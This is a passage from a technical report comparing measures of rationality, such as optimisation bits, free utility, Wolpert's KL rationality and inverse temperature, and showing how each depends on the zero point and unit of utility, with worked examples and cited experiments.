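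The substitution can reverse her preferences. If the utilities are (0, 9, 10), always taking the middle action yields 9, while tossing a coin between the worst and best actions yields 5 on average. Yet the coin toss scores higher, at 0.79 bits compared with 0.585 for the middle action.

No score that depends only on p and the order of the actions can always rank strategies by expected utility. Example B's two strategies have equal expected utilities when V = (0, 1, 2) and different ones when V = (0, 1, 8). The order of the actions is the same in both cases, so such a score gives each strategy the same value in both and cannot match both rankings.

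*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to make the score in bits reflect the sizes of utility differences. It argues that getting the second-best of three outcomes should score higher when that outcome is nearly as good as the best. The proposed measure subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then finds the share of the expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is again the logarithm of one over that share. It no longer depends on the zero point or unit of the utility scale, but it fails on the case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the top two outcomes always supply all of it, and the second-best of three scores 0 bits however good it is.

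The essay rejects its proposal for another reason, which is that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. Adding such an outcome does change the score, but it raises it. In Example B, the best action starts with a share of 2/3, or 0.585 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −100 changes the share to 102/303, or 1.57 bits. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches 1.585 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original value.

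### Which alternatives should count?

A percentile also depends on which alternatives we choose. Example A's player picks the better action 80 per cent of the time. If we compare her only with the two pure strategies, half of them beat her, because one always picks the better action. If we draw mixed strategies uniformly, 20 per cent beat her. If we count only those that pick the better action at least half the time, 40 per cent do.

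Yudkowsky describes a version of this last case. People judging how impressive a solution is tend to ignore the solutions they find obvious, so they measure from a base level of intelligence instead of from random noise. A problem that would defeat a chimpanzee can then seem to require no skill. Choosing what to measure from is similar to choosing a baseline for normalised gain, except that a percentile needs a whole distribution of alternatives and normalised gain needs only a single number.

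Wolpert mentions that the distribution could be non-uniform, for example giving more weight to strategies with high expected utility. He also suggests replacing the yes-or-no comparison between strategies with a smooth increasing function, such as a logistic curve. Either change can undo the invariance. If we weight strategies in proportion to their expected utility, adding a constant to every utility changes the weights. If we apply a logistic curve to differences in expected utility, multiplying the utilities by 10 changes the score.

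Another possible reference is what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this "default" distribution over outcomes, so a score of 2 bits means the default had a one in four chance of doing at least as well. One commenter objects by imagining two adjacent buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though it is no harder. Counting actions avoids this problem when we are scoring a choice. With two buttons, pressing the better one earns 1 bit, however good its effects. But the score then depends on how we list the actions.

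Yudkowsky also wants to use the bits as evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, since a very good outcome would be surprising if nothing were steering towards it. A commenter on his post compares this to a common misuse of p-values. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that no optimiser is present, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. To weigh the evidence, we also need the probability that an agent pursuing the goal would behave as this one did, and that requires a model of how such agents make mistakes.

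## Why entropy alone and free energy are not enough

The Boltzmann distribution is one such model. It balances expected utility against entropy, but neither entropy alone nor free energy, which combines the two, is enough to score rationality.

### Entropy has no direction

Entropy falls as a player improves from tossing a coin to always picking the better action, and it doesn't change when the utility scale does, so low entropy may seem like a good measure of rationality.

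Entropy stays the same when the zero point of the utility scale moves, but only because its formula doesn't contain utility. It measures how predictable a player is, whether or not her choices do her any good. A player who picks the worse action 80 per cent of the time has the same entropy as the player in Example A, and one who always picks the worse action has an entropy of 0, like a perfect player. Replacing V with −V reverses every preference but doesn't change the entropy.

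KL divergence from a prior strategy has the same defect. The prior is what the player would do before thinking about the decision, so the divergence measures how far thinking has moved her. If the prior is uniform, the divergence is ln n − S(p), which is 0.193 for an 80–20 split in either direction. A non-uniform prior can even give the worse strategy a higher score. For example, if a player picks the better action 70 per cent of the time out of habit, improving to 80 per cent gives a divergence of 0.026, while dropping to 20 per cent gives 0.534.

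### Free utility still moves with the offset

To give the score a direction, we can put expected utility back in. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, define "free utility", which in this report's notation is

p·V + S(p)/β.

This measure is the free energy of physics with the sign reversed, because low energy corresponds to high utility. Wolpert explains that a perfectly rational player maximizes the utility term, a player who chooses uniformly maximizes the entropy term, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

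In Example A with β = 1, free utility is 0.8 + 0.500 = 1.300. Adding 9 to the utilities raises it to 10.300. The coin-tosser with utilities (10, 9) has a free utility of 10.193, so he still appears far more rational than the player who scores 1.300. No combination of expected utility and entropy can remove the offset without ignoring V altogether.

The entropy term also gives different scores to strategies that the agent considers equally good. Example B's two strategies have the same expected utility, but at β = 1 their free utilities are 2.011 and 2.073. The second strategy scores higher only because it is more spread out.

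### The free-utility gap

As with regret, we can remove the offset by measuring from the best attainable value. Let q be the Boltzmann distribution for V at the chosen β, so that q(y) = exp(βV(y))/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(y) = [ln q(y) + ln Z]/β. If we average this over the player's choices and add S(p)/β, we get

p·V + S(p)/β = ln Z/β + [Σ p(y) ln q(y) − Σ p(y) ln p(y)]/β = ln Z/β − KL(p‖q)/β.

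Since KL divergence is never negative, the largest possible free utility is ln Z/β, and only q reaches it. The player's free utility falls short of this maximum by KL(p‖q)/β.

In Example A with β = 1, Z = e + 1 = 3.718 and ln Z = 1.313, so the gap is 0.013. Adding 9 to the utilities raises the maximum to 10.313 and the player's free utility to 10.300, so the gap doesn't change. *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (2008) describes the KL divergence to the Boltzmann distribution as proportional to free energy. Strictly, the two are proportional only after we add the constant ln Z, which cancels the offset.

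Unlike entropy, the gap distinguishes a player who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. The table gives the values for V = (1, 0) and β = 1.

| Probability of the better action | Free utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| 0.8 | 1.300 | 0.013 |
| 0.731 (Boltzmann) | 1.313 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.193 | 0.120 |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.613 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.313 |

The gap is larger for a perfect player than for someone tossing a coin, so a small gap does not mean high rationality. The gap is zero only for a player who makes mistakes 27 per cent of the time, the rate predicted for β = 1.

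A larger β reduces this problem. At β = 100, the perfect player's gap is practically zero and the 80 per cent player's is 0.195. As β grows without limit, the entropy term vanishes and the gap becomes regret, which ranks the perfect player first.

At a fixed β, the gap depends on the unit even more than regret does. Multiplying Example A's utilities by 10, without changing the player's behaviour, raises the gap from 0.013 to 1.50, more than a hundredfold, while regret rises only tenfold. The rescaling also changes the Boltzmann player used for comparison, which at β = 1 and utilities (10, 0) picks the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices. If we multiply the utilities by 1.386 instead, the gap falls to zero, because the Boltzmann player then picks the better action 80 per cent of the time, as the player in Example A does.

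### Ortega and Braun's limited agents

These are faults in a score, but Ortega and Braun proposed free utility for a different purpose. They wanted a theory of "bounded rationality", meaning choice by agents with limited time, knowledge or computing power. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), they give the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. If the antelope considered every possible path, the predator would probably eat it before it finished.

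Their 2010 paper starts from behaviour, described by probabilities, and treats a more probable event as a more desirable one. It places three conditions on a utility function that expresses this:

- Utilities are real numbers.
- The utility of two events together is the utility of the first, plus the utility of the second given the first, minus a constant.
- A more probable event has a higher utility than a less probable one.

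For example, the utility of having coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee, plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, minus the constant. Ortega and Braun build the constant into their theory from the start because they think only differences between utilities matter.

The probability of two events together is a product, while the corresponding utilities add up once we set the constant aside. If utility depends only on probability and rises with it, it must therefore be a logarithm:

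U = (1/β) ln P + c.

Here c is the arbitrary constant, and 1/β is the number of units of utility that correspond to one nat of information.

For Example A's player with β = 1, the formula gives her two actions utilities that differ by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.386. With those utilities, her strategy has the highest possible free utility. The same is true of any strategy that gives every action some probability, however foolish, because the formula derives the utilities from the behaviour itself. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges in a footnote that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises. To judge a player, we need a V from a source other than the behaviour being judged, as von Neumann's method already showed.

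The theory of choice does bring in a separate V. The agent begins with a prior strategy Q and moves to the strategy p that maximises

p·V − KL(p‖Q)/β.

The second term is the information penalty for moving away from the prior. If Q is uniform, this expression equals free utility minus (ln n)/β. Since (ln n)/β is the same for every strategy, the best strategy and the size of the gap do not change. With any other prior, the best strategy is proportional to Q(y) exp(βV(y)), so it favours actions the agent was already inclined to take.

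### Why information should cost anything

Ortega and Braun motivate the cost with a molecule in a box. Confining the molecule to half the box with a piston, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to ln 2. Confining it to a quarter takes twice as much, because ln 4 = 2 ln 2. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions involves the same amount of information as confining the molecule to half the box but takes more work, so each has its own conversion factor from information to work.

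Ortega and colleagues give another justification, based on search. An agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If the target set contains an eighth of the options, this takes eight draws on average. Ortega and colleagues make the cost proportional to the logarithm of that number, so that costs add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. Narrowing to half the options and then to a quarter of those has a cost of ln 2 + ln 4 = ln 8, the same as narrowing to an eighth in one step.

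This explains the perfect player's poor result in the table. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the information penalty subtracts ln 2 = 0.693 from her score because she is certain about the better action, but only 0.111 from the Boltzmann player's score because that strategy is less decisive. The perfect player gains 0.269 more expected utility but loses 0.582 more to the penalty, which leaves her gap of 0.313. If processing information really uses one unit of utility per nat, she processed more than this small decision justified. If she simply saw the answer, she used no utility to find it, and the penalty is unjustified.

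An agent that tried to calculate the best trade-off would face a harder problem than its original one, and it would also have to account for the resources that calculation used. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent doesn't reason about its limits. It searches until its resources run out, and only an outside observer would see it as trading utility against information.

An agent can choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities by a simple procedure that doesn't compare all the options. It draws an action y from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(V(y) − t)), where t is a target at least as high as the best utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In Example A with β = 1, a uniform prior and t = 1, it always accepts the better action when drawn and accepts the worse one 37 per cent of the time. It ends up with the better action 73.1 per cent of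 the time, after 1.46 draws on average. Adding 9 to both the utilities and the target doesn't change these results, because the acceptance probability depends on them only through the difference V(y) − t.

Ortega and Braun also compare β to the number of options an agent samples before keeping the best. In their urn example, the agent draws balls numbered 1 to 10 and keeps the highest number. Each further draw helps less than the one before, and with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35. The comparison with β is only approximate. In Example A, keeping the best of one, two or three uniform draws yields the better action with probability 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. A Boltzmann player reaches those probabilities at β = 0, 1.10 and 1.95, so β rises with the amount of search but not in proportion to it. Their general theorem shows that the two kinds of choice become alike as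 β grows, but this is weak support for the comparison because both almost always pick the best option with enough effort.

### Why the offset is no defect here

The highest value of p·V − KL(p‖Q)/β is

(1/β) ln Σ Q(y) exp(βV(y)).

Ortega and Braun call this the "certainty equivalent" of the decision, the sure reward that the limited agent would value as much as getting to make the choice. In Example A with a uniform prior and β = 1, it is 0.620. It falls towards the prior's average utility of 0.5 as β approaches zero and rises towards the best action's utility of 1 as β grows.

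If we add 9 to every utility, the certainty equivalent rises from 0.620 to 9.620, as it should. Suppose the agent can either face Example A's choice or take a sure reward of 0.6. It should face the choice, since 0.620 is more than 0.6. After we add 9, the sure reward is worth 9.6, so the value of the choice must also rise by 9, or the agent would switch to the sure reward for no reason.

The same need arises when one decision leads to another. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) explains that the free energy of a second step serves as the objective for the first. An offset-free number could not serve as that objective, because the agent has to add it to other utilities and compare it with them. Ortega and colleagues therefore call two decision problems equivalent only if they have the same certainty equivalent and the same prior and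 final choice probabilities. Adding 9 to the utilities doesn't change the agent's choices, but it creates a different problem by this definition.

In *The geometry of moral decision making*, Friedrich (2025) interprets the KL term as the pull of moral rules on someone who is also weighing consequences, rather than as the effort of thinking. The mathematics allows either interpretation. In Friedrich's, a large divergence from the prior means that the person has departed far from the rules, regardless of how hard she has thought. When he applies the model to restrictions on constitutional rights, Friedrich leaves β for a legislature or court to set.

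In all these uses, β is an input that describes the agent or the trade-off between utility and information. An observer who has only a player's choices and utility function is not given β. Wolpert's KL rationality is therefore the β that best fits the player's behaviour, and maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how good that fit is.

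## Inverse temperature as a measure of rationality

To estimate β from behaviour, we need the player's utilities V, her strategy p and a rule for picking the Boltzmann distribution closest to p. Wolpert proposed such a rule in his 2004 *Information Theory* paper and restated it in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, a 2005 paper whose title page is now dated 2018.

In laboratory games, experimenters often assume that players choose with exact Boltzmann probabilities, then estimate β from their moves. Wolpert objects that a real player's strategy will almost never match those probabilities exactly. He wants a score for any strategy, including the two in Example B. No Boltzmann player with a finite β would use either, because each gives one action zero probability.

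### Two requirements

Wolpert places two requirements on a rationality score:

1. A Boltzmann distribution for V with exponent β (zero or higher) scores β.
2. Among all strategies that score β, this Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy.

The first requirement fixes the scale. The second matters when an observer knows V and the player's score but not her strategy. Under the maximum entropy principle, the observer should guess the most spread-out strategy with that score, and the second requirement makes this guess a Boltzmann distribution.

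The 2005 paper switches from costs to utilities but keeps the minus sign in the second requirement, so the requirement as written would describe a player who favours her worst actions.

The requirements do not rule out implausible scores. Suppose a score assigns each Boltzmann distribution its own β and every other strategy 0. It meets the first requirement by construction. It also meets the second, because the strategies that score 0 include uniform choice, which has the greatest entropy. Yet in Example B, a player who takes the best action 99 per cent of the time and the worst action otherwise would score 0.

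To rule out such scores, we can add Wolpert's principle that two strategies are equally rational if they have the same expected utility under the same V. As β rises from zero, a Boltzmann player's expected utility rises steadily from the average of V towards its maximum. Every strategy with an expected utility in that range therefore matches exactly one Boltzmann distribution's expected utility, and its score must be that distribution's β. So for players who do at least as well as chance, the first requirement and this principle leave only one possible score.

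### Finding the closest Boltzmann distribution

Wolpert reaches the same score by looking for the best fit. Let q again be the Boltzmann distribution with exponent β. The KL rationality of p is the β that minimises KL(p‖q). Rearranging the earlier formula for free utility gives

KL(p‖q) = ln Z(β) − β(p·V) − S(p).

The player's entropy S(p) does not depend on β, so it has no effect on where the minimum lies. The derivative of ln Z(β) is Σ V(y) exp(βV(y))/Z(β), which is the average of V under q. If we call this average K(β), the slope of the divergence is K(β) − p·V. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

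K(β) = p·V.

A player's KL rationality is therefore the β at which a Boltzmann player would have the same expected utility as she does.

Differentiating once more shows that the slope of K(β) is Σ q(y)V(y)² − K(β)², the variance of V under q. This variance is positive unless all the actions have the same utility. Apart from that case, K(β) rises with β, and the divergence is a strictly convex function of β with at most one minimum.

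In Example A, we need a Boltzmann distribution that gives the better action a probability of 0.8. The odds of that action are exp(β) to 1, so exp(β) = 4 and β = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The fit is perfect, as it always is when there are two actions with different utilities and the player sometimes takes each.

In Example B, both strategies have an expected utility of 1.4. Writing x for exp(β), we need (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²) = 1.4, which gives x = 1.897 and β = 0.640. The fitted distribution is (0.154, 0.292, 0.554). Both (0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) therefore score 0.640, although neither is much like the fitted distribution.

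With more actions we usually have to find β numerically, and Wolpert notes that convexity makes this fast. In Example B, we can start at β = 0, where the average utility is 1 and the variance is 2/3. We need to raise the average by 0.4, so we increase β by 0.4/(2/3) = 0.6. Repeating the calculation at 0.6 adds another 0.040, giving β = 0.640, which is correct to three decimal places.

The second requirement also follows from the formula. At the best fit, p·V equals K(β), and ln Z(β) − βK(β) is the entropy of q, so the remaining divergence is S(q) − S(p). Since this cannot be negative, no strategy with the same score has more entropy than q. In Example B, q has an entropy of 0.975, compared with 0.611 for (0.3, 0, 0.7) and 0.673 for (0, 0.6, 0.4).

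The free-utility gap is the divergence divided by β, so Wolpert's additional description of KL rationality as the β that minimises this gap is not quite right. For (0.3, 0, 0.7), the gap is smallest at a β of about 1.5.

### Does the measure of fit matter?

Wolpert presents KL divergence as one of many ways to measure fit, and says it is by far the most common. The choice of measure affects the scores. If we instead minimise the sum of squared differences between the probabilities, (0.3, 0, 0.7) scores about 1.2 and (0, 0.6, 0.4) about 0.4, even though the player would be indifferent between these strategies.

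Reversing the arguments fails in Example B, where KL(q‖p) is infinite for every finite β because q gives some probability to an action that the player never takes. KL(p‖q) gives equal scores to strategies with equal expected utility, which is a better reason for choosing it than its popularity.

KL rationality also agrees with the maximum-likelihood estimate of β. If a player in Example A takes the better action in eight of ten choices, the β that makes this record most probable is ln 4, which is also the KL rationality of the observed frequencies. The two agree for any single player in a fixed environment, because the logarithm of the record's probability falls as the divergence rises. Wolpert and the experimenters he criticises would therefore compute the same number, but the experimenters treat it as a parameter of the process that produced her choices, while Wolpert treats it as a description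 of how well she did.

### Why the offset cancels

If we add a constant c to every utility, the Boltzmann probabilities become

exp(βV(y) + βc) / Σ exp(βV(y) + βc).

The factor exp(βc) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. The Boltzmann distribution for each β is therefore unchanged, and so is the one closest to p. The condition K(β) = p·V also gives the same β, since both sides rise by c.

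Scoring the players by β corrects the ranking that expected utility gave. The coin-tosser with utilities (10, 9) scores 0, and the player with utilities (1, 0) who usually picks the better action scores 1.386. Adding a constant to either player's utilities doesn't change these scores, but doubling every utility halves β.

In a game, the same cancellation removes any term w in the payoff that depends only on what the other players do. If the players choose independently, w adds the same average amount to the utility of each of our player's actions. In the earlier game, Top was worth 1 more than Bottom, and Right added 10 to both. A player who chooses Top 80 per cent of the time has a KL rationality of 1.386 against Left, Right or any mixture of the two.

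In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting was worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player did, so someone who defects 80 per cent of the time also scores 1.386 against any partner. Her score doesn't reflect the harm she does to her partner either, because that harm affects only his payoff.

This works only if the players choose independently. If the opponent sees the row player's move and answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, whether the row player gets the extra 10 depends on her own move. Top is then worth 1 and Bottom 10, so choosing Top 80 per cent of the time is a mistake. Her KL rationality changes, as it should, to −(ln 4)/9 ≈ −0.154.

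An observer who knows the row player's KL rationality can predict her strategy and her expected utility against either column. If she had more than two actions, he could still predict her expected utility in each environment but not her strategy, because many strategies have the same expected utility.

### Expected utility on a new scale

Because K(β) rises with β, KL rationality ranks strategies under a fixed V exactly as expected utility does. The table shows this for Example B.

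| Expected utility | Normalised gain over uniform choice | KL rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −∞ |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.640 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.305 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.640 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.060 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.724 |
| 2 | 1 | ∞ |

The strategies are in the same order in all three columns, but their spacing differs. An increase in expected utility from 1 to 1.2 adds 0.305 to KL rationality, while an increase from 1.6 to 1.8 adds 0.664. KL rationality rises with expected utility at a rate of one over the variance of V under the fitted distribution. This variance shrinks as the choice concentrates on the best action, so the same gain in expected utility adds more KL rationality.

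In Example A, improving from 50 to 51 per cent correct adds 0.040 to the score, while improving from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.703. The larger increase makes some sense if we care about mistakes, because the second improvement halves them. But both improvements are worth the same 0.01 in expected utility, so someone who cares only about results has no reason to prefer the new spacing.

The spacing matters when we average over players. Suppose one player on the first team is right 99 per cent of the time and the other tosses a coin, while both players on the second team are right 80 per cent of the time. In Example A, the first team has the lower average expected utility (0.745 against 0.8) but the higher average KL rationality (2.298 against 1.386). Average KL rationality can therefore rank groups differently from average expected utility, even though the two measures rank individual strategies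 in the same order under a fixed V.

For ranking strategies in a single game, KL rationality has no advantage over expected utility and takes more work to compute. It has an advantage when V changes, because K(β) depends on all the utilities.

### Should such different strategies score the same?

Both strategies in Example B score 0.640, even though one takes the worst action almost a third of the time and the other never does.

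If KL rationality is meant to measure success, equal scores for the two strategies are appropriate when V is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because the agent is then indifferent between them. If the utilities are sums of money, a cautious person is not indifferent, yet she scores no higher for avoiding the strategy that can leave her with nothing.

The tie fits less well with Wolpert's aim for the score, which is to measure how peaked p is about the best action and others with high utility. One strategy gives the best action a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, so most people would call the first more peaked.

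A starker case is a player who always takes the middle action in Example B. Her expected utility is 1, the same as if she chose uniformly at random, so her KL rationality is 0. A player who tosses a coin between the best and worst actions also scores 0. Both behave very differently from a player who chooses uniformly, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a player ignores her utilities.

KL rationality is also a poor guide to a player's next move when the fit is poor. In Example B, the fitted distribution gives the middle action a probability of 0.292, but one player never takes it and the other takes it 60 per cent of the time. Wolpert can accept this, because he doesn't claim that players follow the fitted distribution. He treats a given β as compatible with every strategy that has the corresponding expected utility. But anyone who uses the score as evidence of what a player is trying to do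 also needs to know how well the distribution fits.

### Perfect play, self-defeating play and equal utilities

A player who always takes the best action has an expected utility of max V. K(β) approaches this value as β grows but never reaches it, so no finite β fits. Wolpert adds infinity to the scale for this case. If several actions tie for best, any mixture of them also scores infinity.

This makes the score very sensitive to single choices when the record is short. If a player in Example A takes the better action in nine choices out of ten, her observed frequencies give a β of 2.197. If she takes it all ten times, β is infinite, although the same player could easily produce either record. One perfect record also makes a group's average score infinite.

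A player who does worse than chance has a negative β. In Example A, picking the better action 20 per cent of the time gives a β of −1.386, and always picking the worse one gives minus infinity. Reversing the sign of V reverses the sign of the score, so KL rationality, unlike entropy, distinguishes a player who favours actions with high V from one who favours actions with low V.

Wolpert mostly leaves negative values of β aside. In the 2004 paper, he argues that players are rarely close to self-defeating and calls uniform choice "perfectly irrational". The 2005 paper covers only players who do at least as well as uniform choice, and it mistakenly gives uniform choice an infinite β instead of zero. It makes sense to put zero at uniform choice, since a player who reliably finds the worst action must be able to tell the actions apart. For example, someone who loses every hand of cards on purpose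 needs to know the game well.

If all actions have the same utility, every β gives the uniform distribution, so no β fits better than any other and the score is undefined. Wolpert sets it to infinity by convention, because no choice can be a mistake when all the actions are equally good. This suits his theory, in which every player at a Nash equilibrium has an infinite β. In the coin-matching game, for example, both players show heads half the time at equilibrium, so heads and tails have the same utility for each of them.

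But the convention makes β jump. A coin-tosser's β is 0 if one action is even slightly better than the other, and infinite if they are equal. Other players' β can change even more sharply near the point where the actions are equal. Suppose a player trying to match her opponent's coin shows heads 80 per cent of the time. If the opponent shows heads 51 per cent of the time, heads and tails are worth 0.51 and 0.49 to her, and her β is ln 4/0.02 = 69.3. If the opponent drops to 49 per cent, her β becomes −69.3, although her behaviour is the same and her expected utility has only fallen from 0.506 to 0.494.

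### Scoring a single move

Wolpert scores a single action by treating it as a strategy that always takes that action. The action's KL rationality is the β at which a Boltzmann player's expected utility equals the action's utility. In Example B, the best action scores infinity, the middle one 0 and the worst minus infinity.

Unlike the percentile of a single action, this score depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities are (0, 1, 8), the middle action is worth less than the average of 3, and its β is −0.243. If they are (0, 9, 10), it is worth more than the average of 6.33, and its β is 0.220. β is therefore positive when an action is better than the average random choice. This addresses a complaint about the score in bits, which ranked a coin toss between the worst and best actions above a guaranteed utility of 9. KL rationality ranks the guaranteed 9 higher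 because the coin toss has a negative β.

Averaging the scores of single moves does not give the score of a strategy. A player who uses (0, 0.6, 0.4) in Example B makes some moves that score 0 and others that score infinity, but her strategy scores 0.640. To score a series of moves under the same V, we must average their utilities and then convert the average to a β.

### Temperature away from equilibrium

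In physics, β is one over the temperature, in suitable units. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) uses temperature as a metaphor for the randomness of players' strategies, calling players "cold" if they choose almost deterministically in their own interest and "hot" if they choose more randomly.

The temperature metaphor works for Boltzmann players but can mislead for others, because KL rationality depends on expected utility, not randomness. The player who always takes the middle action in Example B is completely predictable, but her β is 0, so her temperature is infinite.

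Wolpert also applies his score to physical systems. Actions become states of the system, utility becomes negative energy, and a Boltzmann distribution describes a system at equilibrium. The KL rationality of such a system is one over its ordinary temperature. But we can also compute KL rationality for a system that is not at equilibrium, so Wolpert regards the score as an extension of the usual definition of temperature.

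For example, suppose a system has three states with energies 2, 1 and 0, and occupies them with probabilities 0.3, 0 and 0.7. This is not an equilibrium distribution, but it has the same average energy, 0.6, as the equilibrium distribution with β = 0.640. Wolpert's definition therefore gives it a temperature of 1/0.640 = 1.56, and gives the same temperature to every other distribution with that average energy. The definition alone does not determine what a thermometer attached to such a system would show.

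The comparison with physics is also limited. One traditional derivation of the Boltzmann distribution has the system exchange energy with a large "bath" while their total energy stays fixed. Wolpert concedes that it is not at all clear what quantity would be conserved in a game, so he relies on the maximum entropy principle, which doesn't require a bath. A physical system also has a single energy function, while each player has her own utility function and her own β. Two players in a game therefore have no general tendency to reach the same β, unlike two bodies in contact, which reach the same temperature.

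## Why temperature still depends on the unit of utility

Players' temperatures are also hard to compare because β changes with the unit of utility. Suppose the payoffs in Example A are (100, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the player still picks the better action 80 per cent of the time. The odds of that action are now exp(100β) to 1, so exp(100β) = 4 and β = 0.01386. Her KL rationality has fallen from 1.386 to 0.01386, although her behaviour has not changed.

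The same thing happens with any number of actions. A Boltzmann player with utilities aV and exponent β/a gives each action the weight exp((β/a) · aV(y)) = exp(βV(y)), the same weight as a player with utilities V and exponent β. Changing the unit therefore keeps the same set of Boltzmann distributions but divides each one's exponent by a. The distribution closest to p is the same as before, but its exponent is now β/a.

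Changing the unit of utility does not affect a score's sign, or scores of zero and plus or minus infinity, so KL rationality still shows whether a player does better than chance. But the size of a finite score means little until we fix the unit. For example, a player with payoffs (100, 0) who is right 99 per cent of the time scores 0.046, which is lower than the 0.080 scored by a player with payoffs (1, 0) who is right 52 per cent of the time.

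### Wolpert's first requirement forces this

No score that meets Wolpert's first requirement can be scale-invariant, however it treats strategies that are not Boltzmann distributions, so a better way of fitting β would not help. The requirement is that a Boltzmann distribution for V with exponent β must score β. Take any V with at least two different values, any positive β, and the strategy p proportional to exp(βV). Then R(V, p) = β. For any positive a, p is also proportional to exp((β/a) · aV), which makes it a Boltzmann distribution for aV with exponent β/a, so R(aV, p) = β/a. The two scores differ unless a = 1.

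For Boltzmann players, the requirement that brings in the unit also removes the offset, because adding a constant to V leaves their distributions unchanged.

Wolpert says that β lets us compare one player's rationality under V with another's under V', even if the two functions have different ranges. For example, in the coin-matching game, a player who shows heads 80 per cent of the time against an opponent who shows heads 90 per cent of the time has a β of ln 4/0.8 = 1.733. If the opponent drops to 60 per cent and she still shows heads 80 per cent of the time, her β quadruples to ln 4/0.2 = 6.931, because she favours heads just as strongly for a quarter of the gain. If her β had stayed at 1.733, she would have shown heads only 58.6 per cent of the time.

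Wolpert's predictions assume that a player's β does not depend on her utilities, though he acknowledges that a more sophisticated analysis would let the two vary together. Experiments are needed to test whether β stays fixed when utilities change.

### Behaviour reveals only the product βV

The exponent of a Boltzmann distribution contains β and V only as a product. If a player splits 80–20 between two actions, β times the utility gap is 1.386. A player who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can produce the same split as one who cares little but chooses carefully. Researchers who estimate utilities from choices call this an identification problem, because no amount of data of the same kind can separate the two explanations.

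Ortega and Stocker (2016) faced this problem in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* because they estimated both β and V. They recruited 30 people online to solve timed puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles around a central pattern, and the subject had to colour three central circles so that they matched every patch in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, every subject did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing the length in advance.

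Ortega and Stocker fitted probabilities proportional to P(y) exp(βV(y)), where P(y) is how often the subject chose colouring y overall. They let β vary only with the time allowed and V only with the puzzle. They note that infinitely many combinations of β and V fit equally well. To pick one, they set β to 1 at an arbitrary duration of one second and subtracted each puzzle's certainty equivalent from its utilities. The absolute size of β therefore has no meaning, but we can compare its values at different durations. β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling added about the same amount.

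The average error of the fit was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 for a Boltzmann distribution without P. This is a good result, because the model uses only 37 adjustable numbers plus P to describe the 105 free choice probabilities that each subject gives across five puzzles at three durations.

One of the five puzzles shows how low precision can look like weak preference. Its fitted utilities were comparatively flat, which would mean that the subjects hardly cared which colouring they chose. It is more likely that they cared but had not learned the answer, because they had not trained on this puzzle and were working for the same 10 dollars as on the others. The model cannot represent this, because it applies the same β to all puzzles of the same duration, so any loss of precision on one puzzle appears as weaker preferences. The flatness may also come partly from the calculation, because each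 subject met this puzzle only 15 times, and Ortega and Stocker added one to the count of every choice at every duration, which pulls small samples towards uniform choice.

Wolpert avoids the identification problem by taking V from the rules of the game. This determines β for those payoffs, but we still don't know whether that β can be compared with someone else's.

### Logit choice and the power rule

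Choice with Boltzmann probabilities, which economists call "logit choice", depends on the unit of utility. The power rule instead makes the probability of an action proportional to V(y) raised to a power λ, so it depends on the offset but not on the unit. The table gives the probability of the better action under each rule, with β set so that the two rules agree in the first row.

| Utilities | Logit, β = 0.462 | Power rule, λ = 1 |
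|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (8, 2), doubled | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| (14, 11), with 10 added | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The power rule is logit choice applied to the logarithms of the utilities, because V^λ = exp(λ ln V). Multiplying every utility by a positive constant a adds ln a to every logarithm, which does not change the logit choice probabilities.

We could score a player by her best-fitting λ instead of her best-fitting β, but that would bring back the zero-point problem. In Example A, the worse action has utility 0, so any positive λ predicts that she never takes it. Adding 1 to both utilities gives (2, 1), and λ = 2 then fits her 80–20 split exactly. Adding 9 gives (10, 9), and fitting the same split then takes λ = 13.2. The power rule also needs utilities that are never negative. It suits quantities that have a natural zero but no agreed unit, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities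 have no natural zero.

With two actions, a rule that depends on neither the offset nor the unit of utility gives the better action the same probability whether one euro or a million is at stake, because we can rescale any two different utilities to (1, 0). If people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, any rule that describes their choices has to depend on the unit or the offset.

### Temperatures fitted to games

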